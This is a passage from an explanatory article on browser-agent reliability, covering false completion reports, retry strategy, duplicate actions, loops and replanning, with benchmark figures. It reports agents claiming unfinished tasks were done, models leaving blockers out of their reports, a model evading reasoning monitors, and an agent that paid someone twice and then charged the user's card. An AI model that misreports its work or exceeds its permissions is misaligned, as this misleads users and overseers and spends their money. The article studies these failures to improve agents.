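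The human figures are also uncertain. The ten-point difference is 14 tasks, and its margin of error is about ten points either way if the two sets of attempts are treated as independent samples. Different people did the ordinary and changed versions of each task, so nobody could learn the answer in advance, but differences in personal skill also affected the result. The four people's first-attempt pass rates on the ordinary sites ranged from 60% to 89%. When someone else repeated 35 of the assignments, the two people's second attempts had the same outcome only 69% of the time.

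At first, people also failed almost a quarter of the tasks on the ordinary sites. The benchmark therefore partly measures attention to detail in long instructions, which the Gmail and Booking tasks especially require.

### 160 runs without an admitted failure

BreakingWeb does not report how often agents admitted failure when nothing on the site had been altered. A developer working alone tested this on a small scale, with four tasks on simple practice pages. Two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, attempted each task 20 times, for 160 runs in total. After each run, the harness checked the page against a condition that the developer had fixed in advance and hidden from the agent. The table counts runs in which the agent reported success and the check failed:

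| Task | Mistral Small | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Log in | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Add a set number of elements | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Operate controls that change | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Delete elements until one remains | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

That makes 91 false reports of success. In five more runs, Mistral Small ran out of steps without concluding anything. No agent in the 160 runs reported that it had failed.

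The agents could report failure when the evidence was obvious. In a separate test, the developer ended the login session partway through the task. In 18 of 20 runs, Mistral Small detected that the login page was back and reported that the session had ended. This fits the BreakingWeb results, where visible errors did less harm than false confirmations.

In 34 of 89 login attempts, Llama 3.3 70B, an earlier model in the same project, logged in, correctly took the "Logout" link as a sign of success, and then clicked the link. In one of these runs, it then reported that the "Login" link proved it had logged in, although the link showed that it was now logged out. Re-reading the page may therefore not reveal a mistake if the model that made it also interprets the evidence.

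The experiment is too small and simple to show how often browser agents in general report unfinished tasks as done. Both models failed nearly every attempt at two of the tasks, which could mean that the instructions were unclear or the check was wrong. Nobody else has repeated the runs, and neither model was among the strongest available in 2026.

### Newer models

Better models may make fewer mistakes but still leave problems out of their reports. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the two new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI says added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

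OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception", which appears to cover the same behavior, though the name suggests something different from what happened in the product return. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no sign in that run that anything was wrong, whereas a model that runs into a missing file and leaves it out of its report has seen the obstacle. Clearer evidence from the website would help in the first case but not in the second, where the model already has the evidence but doesn't share it with the user. The system card's tests did not involve browser agents, so they can't show whether GPT-6.2 would have opened the order.

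Early testers also complained of premature task completion and unproductive loops, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*. OpenAI replied that some testers had missed last-minute improvements, but acknowledged that there was more to improve. Without a count of runs, these reports show that the problem persisted but not how often it occurred.

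A widely reported ranking of browser agents by the company Decodo, which scored 45 agents on ten functions, does not measure whether agents falsely report tasks as done. TechRadar's headline, *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks*, continues "despite claiming they can", but this refers to the vendors' advertising, not to agents' reports about their own runs. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *AI agents fail to ace browsing tasks in Decodo test*, Decodo first scored how clearly each vendor documented a function and then tested selected claims in practice. Purchases and other transactions got the lowest average, 0.43 out of 2. Since documentation counts toward the score, a vendor that never mentions purchases could lower that average without its agent failing at one.

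### Checking the result independently

The simplest check is for the agent to load the page where the change should appear after its last action and compare it with the instruction. This check was missing from the product return. The harness can require it so that the model can't skip it. For a return, the rule might be to open the order and look for a return status. For a purchase, the check should also compare the product's full name, quantity and price with what the user asked for. Claude Opus 4.7 ordered the wrong product, and a check that only looked for an order would have passed it.

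Different checks catch different errors. ClawBench (Zhang et al.) inspects the data an agent is about to send, which reveals a wrong date or a missing field. This would not have caught the failed return, where the agent's request was presumably correct but never reached the server. A second model that reads only the trajectory would have seen the same false confirmation as the agent. Comparing the server's data before and after the run is the most reliable method, but usually only the site's owner has the necessary access. A user's agent has to rely on a freshly loaded page or a separate channel such as a confirmation email.

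A model may also evade checks that read its reasoning. According to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading such monitors. Checking the order page avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the model wrote.

How much would a check help? Suppose a fraction *f* of the runs an agent declares finished have failed. A check catches a fraction *c* of those and wrongly rejects a fraction *w* of the good ones. Among the runs that pass the check, the share that failed is then

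*f*(1 − *c*) / [*f*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *f*)(1 − *w*)]

For Gemini 3.1 Pro on the changed sites, *f* is 0.54. If a check caught 80% of the failures (*c*) and rejected 5% of the good runs (*w*), about 20% of the runs it accepted would still be failures. These values of *c* and *w* are invented because nobody has measured them for these agents.

Catching a failure also doesn't repair it. The verification step in the data-broker audit lowered the reported completion rate without completing any more forms. In BreakingWeb, 11% of all changed runs were failures in which the main change was a false confirmation. If re-reading had repaired all of them, the average pass rate would have risen from about 33% to 44%. The gain could be larger because other tasks contain false confirmations as a secondary change, but agents would have failed some of these tasks even on an ordinary site.

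BreakingWeb recommends re-reading the website's state before ending a run, and suggests training agents on changed sites so that they learn to do this, but it tests neither idea. The lone developer planned to compare Llama 3.3 70B with and without a check after each action, but the company hosting the model withdrew it before the comparison began. A direct test would only require rerunning the 504 false-confirmation runs with a compulsory page reload before the agent may finish, and counting how many more pass.

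Such a test should also count duplicate actions. A page loaded right after a save can show old data even though the save worked, and BreakingWeb includes outdated responses among its changes. If an agent submits a return request, doesn't see it on the order page and immediately submits another, it may create two. It should wait and reload the page first, especially if the action spends money or can't be undone.

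## Retrying after temporary faults: tests with injected errors

Temporary faults pass without anyone repairing them, so a retry often works. For example, a page may load slowly, a server may return errors for a few seconds, or a site may refuse requests for a minute because it has received too many. A lasting fault, such as a deleted page or an account without the necessary permission, stays until someone changes something, and retrying only uses up the step budget. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, also describe intermittent faults, which come and go in bursts, so an agent can get past one and meet it again two pages later.

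The page itself may only display "Something went wrong", which fits either kind of fault. The server's status code is more informative, so the harness should pass it to the model. The table follows a list of faults with which Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested agents on simulated services such as billing and email:

| What the agent receives | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| Code 503, "try again later" | Retry |
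| Code 429, too many requests | Wait as long as the site asks, then retry |
| Code 503 again and again | Stop and report an outage |
| Code 400, a field has a new name | Correct the request |
| A timeout or code 500 after submitting something | Check whether it worked before retrying |

A 503 error at the start of a long outage looks the same as one that clears in a second, so an agent can only tell them apart by retrying.

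### Waiting longer between attempts

Four immediate retries may all fail during the same two-second fault. Programmers therefore often use exponential backoff, in which the program doubles its wait after each failure. With waits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, four retries cover 15 seconds and put less load on the server. If the site specifies a waiting time, the agent should use that instead.

The harness can wait for a slow page to load, so the model doesn't have to read an unchanged page every second. Slow pages were among the less harmful changes in BreakingWeb, but agents there could take up to 40 actions per run.

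Some tests of retrying don't show whether a longer wait helps or whether the model would choose to wait. The fault simulator in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) makes 20% of calls fail by default, then allows up to three recovery attempts with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. About 10.5% of faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) remain after all three attempts. The delays are only 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 seconds, and they don't affect the success rate, which depends only on the attempt number. The simulator also makes the attempts itself, so the model never has to decide whether to wait.

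### How many retries are worthwhile?

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose 30% of the obstacles an agent meets are lasting. A retry against a lasting obstacle always fails, and a retry against a temporary fault fails 20% of the time, independently of earlier retries. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an obstacle is lasting after *k* failed retries is

P(lasting | *k* failures) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2ᵏ)

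Out of 1,000 obstacles, 300 are lasting and 700 are temporary. After one retry, all 300 lasting obstacles remain, along with 140 of the temporary ones, so 300 of the remaining 440 (68%) are lasting. A second retry leaves 300 and 28, which makes 91%. The chance that the next retry works is 80% of whatever chance remains that the fault is temporary:

| Failed retries so far | Chance the obstacle is lasting | Chance the next retry works |
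|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 56% |
| 1 | 68% | 25% |
| 2 | 91% | 7% |
| 3 | 98% | 1% |

The first retry is clearly worthwhile, and the second usually is if retrying is quick and harmless. A third would work in about 1 in 15 cases, so after two failed retries the agent should normally try another approach or report the problem.

The right limit depends on how common lasting obstacles are. Iannillo and colleagues classified problems reported on GitHub for tools that agents use through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to software. In the test profile they built from these reports, 91.3% of faults were permanent, 8.0% intermittent and 0.75% transient. If 90% of obstacles were lasting, even the first retry would work only 8% of the time. But people seldom report an error that disappears when they reload, so temporary faults are surely more common in practice than in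 this sample. This is why Iannillo and colleagues treat the profile as a stress test.

It also matters whether retries are independent. If a site is down for ten minutes, three retries within five seconds will all fail. If quick retries against a temporary fault fail 80% of the time instead of 20%, two failures raise the chance of a lasting obstacle only from 30% to 40%. Longer waits make each failure better evidence of a lasting obstacle, so a retry limit should come with a minimum waiting time.

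Two retries are too many when a bot check has already rejected the session or when the button the agent is trying to click is still covered.

### WAREX: adding faults to existing benchmarks

In the October 2025 version of WAREX, Kara and colleagues used fault injection, which means deliberately causing errors, to test whether browser agents retry when they should. All of the browser's traffic passed through a proxy, a program between the browser and the website. The test browser trusted the proxy's security certificate, so the proxy could decrypt a page, replace it with an error and encrypt it again. The website, the agent and the benchmark needed no code changes.

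The proxy produced three kinds of fault. For a network error, it waited ten seconds and then displayed an error page. For a server error, it returned code 500. It also delayed a page's JavaScript files by ten seconds, which left images missing or buttons not working. In each case, the researchers expected the agent to refresh the page, as a person would.

They ran three agents, all using GPT-4o, on 660 WebArena tasks, 112 tasks from REAL (a set of imitation websites) and all 643 WebVoyager tasks. They then repeated the network and server tests with an added prompt that told the agent to refresh after a temporary error. The success rates were:

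| Condition | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 12.4% | 17.0% | 42.0% |
| Network error | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| Network error, refresh prompt | 7.1% | 3.6% | 41.0% |
| Server error | 5.3% | 7.1% | 30.0% |
| Server error, refresh prompt | 9.0% | 8.9% | 41.0% |

On WebArena, the agent mostly gave up after errors, averaging about three steps with either kind of error compared with 12.6 without faults. The refresh prompt recovered roughly 40% of the success rate lost to network errors and half of that lost to server errors. These gains amount to three to four percentage points, and the agent rarely succeeded even without faults.

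The prompt did little to help the agent on REAL. With network errors, it raised the average number of steps from 6.3 to 19.0, but the agent solved four tasks with the prompt and five without it. Kara and colleagues don't report how often each network or server error recurred. If the error page kept coming back, the fault was lasting and refreshing could not have helped.

The WebVoyager results are the hardest to interpret. In the results table, the prompt undid almost all the damage, with a gain of 11 points for server errors, but the paper's main text gives that gain as 0.25%. This agent's harness also sent it to Google when it met an error, and the new prompt told it to refresh "rather than using Google", so some of the improvement may come from removing an unhelpful rule. Kara and colleagues suggest that the agent declared tasks infeasible when the network failed, but it averaged 24.4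 of its 30 allowed steps in those runs, so it usually kept trying for a long time.

Slow scripts had little effect on WebVoyager, where success rose by 2%, but did more harm on the other two benchmarks. How much delay an agent tolerated depended on its browser-control software. Agents using Playwright got noticeably worse with delays over five seconds, while the agent using Selenium, an older tool, coped with delays of up to 30 seconds. A harness that waits longer for a page can prevent some failures that the model would otherwise have to handle.

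Training may work better than a prompt. In the 2026 journal version, Kara and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on runs in which an agent met a fault and recovered. Its recovery rate rose by a relative 88.9%. The gain is hard to judge without the starting rate, since it could be from 9% to 17% or from 45% to 85%.

GPT-4o was already an old model when Kara and colleagues tested it. In September 2026, Li found that eight newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, completed the task 99% of the time in the simplest case, where a request had timed out or returned code 500 without taking effect. These models used structured tools, so browser agents may do worse. But for recent models, knowing when a retry is safe seems to be harder than remembering to retry.

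### ReliabilityBench: does written self-criticism help?

Reflexion's written critique of a failed attempt should help if the agent made a mistake. But if the server merely timed out, the critique might lead the agent to change a request that was correct.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, January 2026) compared plain ReAct with Reflexion on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The agents called software tools such as "book meeting" and did not use a browser. At the 0.2 fault setting, 15–20% of tool calls went wrong. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67.3%).

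Gupta concludes that ReAct recovers better, probably because its retry logic is simpler. But the difference is within chance. The overall recovery rate is 73 out of 99, or 73.7%, so the standard error of the difference is

√[0.737 × 0.263 × (1/47 + 1/52)] ≈ 0.089

Dividing the gap of 0.135 by its standard error of 0.089 gives *z* ≈ 1.5. If the two designs recovered equally well, a gap at least this large would appear in about one comparison in eight. The evidence is even weaker if several faults came from the same run, because their outcomes are not independent.

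The recovery rates may also be a poor measure of the agents' judgment. ReliabilityBench decides at random, separately for each call, whether to inject a fault, so an agent that immediately repeated a failed call had a better than 80% chance of a normal response. ReAct's recovery rate of 80.9% is about what an agent would achieve by simply repeating failed calls.

Gupta also reports that rate limits were the most damaging fault because agents tended to abandon the task. Agents passed 75 of 80 runs (93.75%) with only rate limits and 79 of 80 (98.75%) with only timeouts. That difference is too small to rank the two faults.

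Li's larger experiment offers better evidence on self-criticism. In one version, the harness prompted the model to reflect after every tool error, which made almost no difference. The share of runs in which everything happened exactly once fell from 79% to 78% for GPT-6 Sol and from 74% to 71% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and stayed at 77% for Claude Opus 5.5.

### When a retry does harm

Repeating a search or setting the same alarm twice changes nothing, but repeating a payment, an order or a message can create a second one. *RetryBench* (2026) distinguishes three possibilities after a timeout: the action may have failed before it began, may still be running, or may have finished without its result being visible yet. A retry completes the task in the first case and creates a duplicate in the other two.

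*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to send $200 on Venmo to each of eight coworkers. The first payment, to Alex, went through, but the server returned a 500 error. In one run, the agent looked up its payments to Alex before continuing. In another, it started again from Alex without checking and paid him twice. The extra $200 emptied the Venmo balance, so the agent paid the last coworker with the user's card. The task's automatic grading missed the duplicate because it only checked who had received money and whether each payment was $200.

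Refreshing a page can cause the same problem. If an agent presses "Place order" and then reloads the next page, the browser may send the order form again. The WAREX prompt is therefore good advice on a product page but dangerous after the agent has submitted a form.

Repeated logins carry a different risk, because many sites lock an account after several wrong passwords. A "wrong password" message suggests a problem that waiting won't fix, so the agent should ask the user instead of trying the same password again. Retrying can also make rate limits worse, because each retry is another request, and a site that first limits requests may later suspend the account. ReliabilityBench lists a 429 (rate-limit) response as recoverable and an account suspension as unrecoverable.

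Automatic retries in the harness are especially risky because the model may get no record of them. Li tested a common setup in which the software retries after timeouts and server errors up to three times, with exponential backoff. The share of runs in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Retrying with backoff suits pages that the agent only reads. After a submission, the harness should report the uncertain result to the model instead of repeating the action.

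### Checking whether the first attempt worked

An agent can avoid placing a duplicate order by checking a fresh page before it tries again. The same check would have exposed the failed product return in BreakingWeb. It works well when the action succeeded and only the confirmation was lost. In runs with this fault, Li found that six leading models created a duplicate 0.5% of the time, because they nearly always checked first. Two weaker models created duplicates in 18% of these runs. Each task ended with an instruction to do everything exactly once. When Li removed it for six models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% across the faults that a check could resolve.

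Checking is less reliable while the first request is still pending. The leading models created duplicates in 56% of runs where the request took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it. GPT-6 Astra did so in 25% of these runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 68%. The agents typically checked, found nothing and resubmitted before the original request went through.

*Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (2026) reports a small browser test in which a page saved a change five seconds after a button click. In all three trials, Playwright reported the click as complete before the site had saved anything. This was correct behavior, since Playwright only guarantees that the click is delivered, but an agent that checked at that moment would have found no change.

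Checking whether an order went through before resubmitting it cannot fully prevent duplicates. Until a delayed request takes effect, the agent sees the same timeout and the same empty order list as it would if the request had failed. An agent that resubmits after ten minutes will duplicate any order that takes longer. Li proved this limit formally and measured how often different waiting times before the check led to a correct result. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting 60 seconds worked in 43% of runs, and waiting 120 seconds worked in 99%. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour worked in only 84%.

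Websites can reduce the risk of duplicate actions with idempotency keys. Each key is a unique label for one intended action, and the server carries out each label only once, so resending an order with the same key doesn't create a second order. In Li's tests, offering keys for every action that could create a duplicate cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. An agent that works by clicking usually can't add a key itself, so the site's developers have to build it into the page.

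Even with idempotency keys, someone has to find out whether an interrupted action took effect. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Song Xu (2026) replayed recorded model responses while crashing the software around the agent or repeating its requests. The full system repeated none of 200 actions, while each of three simpler versions repeated 117. When Xu turned off the step that looks up the result after a crash, the system still made no duplicates. But in all 100 tests where it crashed just after an action took effect, it could not determine whether the action had happened.

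When the agent can't tell whether an action went through, it should ask the user before repeating anything with serious consequences. In Li's tests, leading models asked a simulated operator in 87% of the faulty runs where they had no way to check, and created duplicates in 13%. Where they could check, they relied on what they saw and created duplicates in 28% to 31%. Users also can't rely on the final report to reveal a duplicate, because the agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that contained one.

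## Loops and replanning: 102 failed runs on WebArena-Lite

One or two retries are often sensible, but some agents keep repeating steps that bring them nothing new. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as an action repeated with the same inputs and the same result. Reloading a page that failed to open is not a loop if the page then opens, because the result is new. The repeats need not be consecutive, so an agent that scrolls down, up and down again over the same text is looping.

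### How a loop starts

Suppose an agent has to find a sales report in a store's administration pages. It clicks "Reports", but the menu doesn't open. The instruction and the page haven't changed, so clicking "Reports" looks as good as it did the first time. Only the record of the failed click gives the model a reason to try something else.

Harnesses often shorten the record of earlier steps to save space. Chen and colleagues measured the effect on 300 histories from an agent running Qwen3-8B on CodeGym, a set of tasks that agents solve by calling software tools. The agent repeated its latest call 3.3% of the time when the call and its result were still in the history, and 48.8% of the time when both were removed.

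Keeping the full history doesn't prevent loops, though. The same agent still looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history, compared with 57.3% when the harness summarized older steps. A growing history may encourage repetition, because each useless click adds another example for the model to imitate. Summarizing may increase looping less in browser agents than these figures suggest, because the CodeGym harness began summarizing at 4,096 tokens, whereas BreakingWeb's allows 26,000.

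Looping runs also fail more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its looping runs and 12% of the others. But a hard task can cause both the loop and the failure, so a training experiment by Chen and colleagues better tests whether loops do harm. They paired each looping action, as a bad example, with the first different action that later led to something new. After training on 8,000 such pairs, Qwen3-8B looped in 6.1% of runs instead of 57.3% and took about a third as many steps, but its success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. Two larger Qwen models gained about seven points each. Loops in the smallest model seem to have been mostly a symptom of not knowing what to do, which is how Guan and colleagues interpret the loops in ComponentBench, while the larger models made better use of the steps they saved.

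### What went wrong first

The most detailed study of loops in a browser dates from October 2026. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, ran GPT 5.5 on 165 tasks selected from WebArena, then reviewed the failures by hand. In each failed run, the reviewers looked for the first consequential error, meaning the earliest action, omission or unfounded belief that seriously hurt the agent's chance of finishing within its step budget. They labeled 102 failures from the agent's best setting, which had a limit of 25 steps:

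| First consequential error | Runs |
|---|---|
| Scrolling up and down without learning anything new | 32 |
| Running out of steps before reaching the right page | 13 |
| Answering too early | 13 |
| Invalid action format | 9 |
| Incomplete form or edit | 8 |
| Repeating exactly the same action | 7 |
| Wrong value, person or item | 6 |
| Click that changed nothing | 4 |
| Repeating searches | 3 |
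| Unsupported guess | 3 |
| Moving in circles between pages | 2 |
| Other | 2 |

Scrolling, repeated actions, repeated searches and circling between pages account for 44 of the 102 failed runs, or 43%. Repetition was even more common in *BrowserForge* (2026), which sorted 100 runs of a much smaller model on live websites. In 29 runs the agent clicked the same unresponsive spot at least four times, in 22 it kept going back, and in 20 it ended with a string of scrolls.

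An agent can also stop one step before finishing a task. In one audited task, which concerned a February sales report, the agent worked out the right period and entered the dates but never ran the report. Its notes still recorded substantial progress.

The labels depend on the reviewers' judgment, and Gan and colleagues don't report how often two reviewers agreed. Scrolling is especially hard to label as the first error, because an agent usually starts scrolling when it can't find something, perhaps because it is already on the wrong page.

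The harness probably contributed too. GPT 5.5 solved at most 38% of the tasks. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) reports 47.7% for a plain ReAct agent running GPT-4o, a much older model, on a 155-task version of the benchmark. The task sets and scoring methods differ, but a newer model should not have done worse unless something held it back. Scrolling may be part of the explanation, because a text version of a page often doesn't show whether scrolling would reveal anything more. The harness in *WebOperator* gives the model the whole page when it fits and turns scrolling off.

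The reviewers also corrected the scores. WebArena's automatic scorer had rejected 114 runs in this setting, but in 12 of them the agent had done what the user asked, for example by giving a correct answer in an unexpected format. Across four GPT 5.5 settings, the reviewers reclassified 47 rejected runs as successes. They reviewed only rejected runs, so any run that the scorer wrongly accepted still counts as a success.

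### Comparing the intended result with the actual one

All four GPT 5.5 settings included a structured memory. After every action, a model compares the pages before and after it and records the intended effect, the observed result, and whether the action worked ("yes", "partial" or "no"). The model then updates a running summary of verified facts, obstacles, progress and next steps, which the agent reads before choosing its next action. If a click fails to open the "Reports" menu, the next prompt should include a note that the click didn't work.

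Gan and colleagues tested the memory's effect only on Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model. The model solved 23 of the 165 tasks without the memory and 31 with it, according to the automatic scorer. They ran each task once per setting. If the two sets of runs are treated as independent samples, a gap of at least eight tasks would arise by chance about one time in four.

The memory didn't stop GPT 5.5 from looping, since the 32 scrolling failures happened with it switched on. This is possibly because a scroll usually works as intended. The page moves, the comparison comes back "yes", and the note for that step doesn't show that the agent has seen the text before.

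A memory written by the model can also be wrong. In seven of the 102 failed runs, the model recorded the task as 100% complete. The reviewers separately measured progress in 40 failed runs where the agent had used all its steps. The highest share of the task's requirements that the agent completed in each run averaged 56.2%, and it never completed them all.

### Written procedures

The second aid was a written guide to the task, based on earlier procedures. For a question about January's best-selling products, the steps in the guide are to open Reports and then Bestsellers, set the period to "Month", enter the dates, run the report and check for three rows. The guide doesn't give the answer. Guides were available for 143 of the 165 tasks.

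| GPT 5.5 setting | Solved, automatic scorer | Solved, after review |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, 15 steps | 49 | 58 |
| Memory and guide, 15 steps | 49 | 61 |
| Memory, 25 steps | 43 | 57 |
| Memory and guide, 25 steps | 51 | 63 |

At 25 steps, the corrected total was 63 with the guide and 57 without it. The agent solved 20 tasks only with the guide and 14 only without it. If the guide made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur 39% of the time (*p* = .392), so the experiment doesn't show that guides help overall. With only one run per task, many of the 34 differences may be ordinary variation between runs.

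On the 20 tasks that the agent solved only with a guide, its average number of actions fell from 15.0 to 8.9, and the number of runs that hit the step limit fell from seven to one. But when the task was to find the café nearest a library, an incomplete guide led the agent to a café it had no evidence for. The agent also failed the February sales report task with the guide, after completing it without one. Gan and colleagues note that guides can do harm when they leave out the final confirmation.

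Guides produced the largest net gain, four tasks, in store administration, where reports and settings stay in fixed places. The agent solved two fewer map tasks with guides than without them. One guide revealed so much of an intermediate answer that the researchers flagged it as a possible leak.

### Why more steps may not help

With memory alone, GPT 5.5 solved 58 tasks with a limit of 15 steps and 57 with a limit of 25. Gan and colleagues warn against comparing the two limits directly. An agent that behaved identically for the first 15 steps could solve fewer tasks with 25 only by spoiling a task it had already finished, so a difference of one task is most likely variation between runs.

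Ten more steps helped less than might have been expected. By the model's own estimates, the first two actions added 23.6 and 19.0 percentage points of progress on average, and the sixth added 4.2. Later steps were more often used for checking, recovering and exploring the same places again, and an agent that is already looping will usually use extra steps to repeat the loop.

*CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) found the same with small models on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Doubling the budget from 50 to 100 steps left Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B at about 35%. In its failure analysis, longer budgets and histories mostly turned runs that had run out of steps into false completions.

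More steps do help when the original budget is too short or when the agent has other approaches to try. In *VLAA-GUI* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a more elaborate system using Gemini 3 Flash solved 43.2% of OSWorld tasks in 15 steps, 63.1% in 50 and 68.8% in 100. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it solved 64.1%, 71.1% and 71.7%, so almost all the gain came by step 50.

### Breaking a loop

The simplest defense against loops is to end the run, as the harness in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) does when an agent repeats an action more than three times on the same page. This saves steps but leaves the task unfinished. Planning everything in advance hardly reduced repetition in that study, where 19% of the planning agent's actions were repeats, compared with 21% for an agent that chose one step at a time.

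Another option is to warn the model that it is looping. When Lee and Choi tried this, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B repeated the same action 61.5% of the time, and 92.8% of its recovery attempts failed. Blocking the repeated action doesn't solve the problem either. When Chen and colleagues' harness blocked duplicate calls, Qwen3-8B still generated one in 71.3% of tasks.

Lee and Choi's own method makes the model choose among real alternatives:

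1. A fixed rule compares the proposed action with recent ones and flags repeats, including cycles of two to four actions.
2. The model confirms that it is stuck, since some repetition is legitimate, such as pressing "Next" through a long list.
3. The model proposes four actions for the current screen.
4. The harness removes proposals that continue the loop or declare the task finished.
5. The model picks one of those left. If none remain, the original action goes ahead.

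A second check lets the agent finish only if every sampled proposal marks the task as done. This check was needed because loop recovery alone turned some loops into false completions. Together, the two checks raised Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B's success rate on OSWorld from 35.3% to 38.8%, averaged over five runs, and took 10% more time.

Han and colleagues' system responds in stages. If an action fails twice without changing the screen, the agent must switch to another kind of action, such as a keyboard shortcut instead of a click. If the screen stays the same for three observations, the agent must change its strategy. A separate model also reviews the recent steps and can forbid the repeated action. An agent scrolling up and down would not trigger the first two rules, because the screen changes every time, so only the reviewing model could catch the loop.

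Models that rarely loop gain little from such a system. Removing it lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate only from 71.67% to 71.63%, although the system nearly halved Gemini 3 Flash's wasted steps.

### Going back and trying another route

After escaping a loop, the agent is still where the loop began, which may be the wrong page, and it has to decide how much of its earlier work to keep. The replanning prompt in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) contains the failed plan and an instruction to either start over or continue from the last successful action.

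*STRUCTUREDAGENT* (2026) stores the plan as a tree so the agent can replace only the part that failed. Some branches list steps that must all succeed, such as finding a product and adding it to the cart. Others list alternatives, such as searching by name or browsing a category. The system beat AgentOccam, an earlier web agent, by 7–10% on complex tasks.

Other methods search the website itself. *BEAP-Agent* (2026) returns to the nearest earlier screen that still has untried actions. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, introduced a search that goes to the most promising page instead:

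1. A model scores the current page from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to lead to the goal.
2. The agent proposes up to five actions and tries each one.
3. The resulting pages join a queue, ranked by the score of the page they came from.
4. The agent goes to the page at the front of the queue and repeats the process.
5. The search ends when a page scores high enough or the agent has examined 20 pages. The agent then returns to the best page it found.

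On WebArena, search raised GPT-4o's success rate from about 15% to 19.2%. On VisualWebArena, a related benchmark with images, an agent with search scored 26.4% when limited to five actions, while an agent without search scored 19.8% when allowed 30. The five-action limit understates the work involved in search, because the agent could examine up to 20 pages before choosing each action.

Dihan and colleagues measured what each part of a search system adds, using GPT-4o on their 155 tasks:

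| Version | Tasks solved | Actions generated per task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct | 74 | 9.3 |
| With invalid actions filtered out | 83 | 8.7 |
| With several varied proposals per step | 85 | 25.3 |
| With plain tree search | 80 | 24.8 |
| Full system | 93 | 31.3 |

Filtering out actions that could not work, such as clicking a disabled button, produced almost half of the total gain and made runs slightly shorter. Plain tree search lowered the score. The full system did better by ranking actions more carefully and checking each return to an earlier page, but the model had to generate more than three times as many actions as in plain ReAct. Differences of a few tasks could be due to chance.

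To go back, the full system opens a second tab and loads the nearest earlier page that has its own address and survives a refresh. It then repeats the few actions needed to restore the earlier state, comparing the page with a saved copy before each one. If the two don't match, it abandons the attempt and leaves the original tab unchanged.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Suppose an agent has to post a link in a machine-learning forum but posts it in a general programming forum. The "Back" button returns it to the form, but the post stays on the server. If the agent now posts in the right forum, the site will have two posts. If it restores an earlier state by repeating its actions from the start, it may submit the wrong post again. Any forum pages it saved before the post are also out of date.

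Koh and colleagues' search tries several actions to see where they lead. This is reasonable in a test environment, but on a real account, one of those trial clicks could place an order.

Dihan and colleagues try to delay destructive actions until they are worthwhile. Before acting, their system flags most buttons and the Enter key as potentially destructive, except for buttons with labels such as "search" or "back". Afterward, it checks the requests the browser sent. A GET request normally only reads data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change something. Only about 37% of the flagged actions turned out to be destructive by this test. The test can also be wrong, since some sites use POST for ordinary searches.

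After a destructive action, the system discards all its earlier pages and starts a new search from the current one. This prevents the agent from returning to a state that no longer exists, but it doesn't undo the action. To remove a mistaken post, for example, the agent has to find a "Delete" button, if the site has one, and treat the correction as a new task.

### Remembering where pages are

In *R2D2*, Huang, Basu and colleagues (2025) had a ReAct agent attempt WebArena tasks and stored every page it visited in a map, along with the actions that led from one page to another. An agent with this map has less need to search for pages.

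When a run fails, a model first classifies the failure by whether the agent ever reached the pages it needed. If the agent didn't, R2D2 searches the stored map for a better route with the standard A\* algorithm, which weighs the distance already covered against the language model's estimate of how promising each page is. If the agent did reach the right pages, the model finds the first wrong action, keeps the steps before it and writes a note on what to do differently. For later tasks, R2D2 retrieves similar routes and notes as examples.

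One task asked for the billing name on the oldest completed order. An ordinary GPT-4o agent opened an order and gave the wrong name. R2D2 went to the order list, sorted it by date, filtered for completed orders and found the right one.

R2D2 solved 27.3% of WebArena tasks with GPT-4o, compared with 13.1% for ReAct and 19% for Koh and colleagues' tree search. It averaged 13.1 steps per task, excluding the steps it spent building its memory, compared with 33.8 for tree search. It also worked through the tasks in several rounds, so some of the gain may come from having more attempts. One pass through the benchmark cost about $200.

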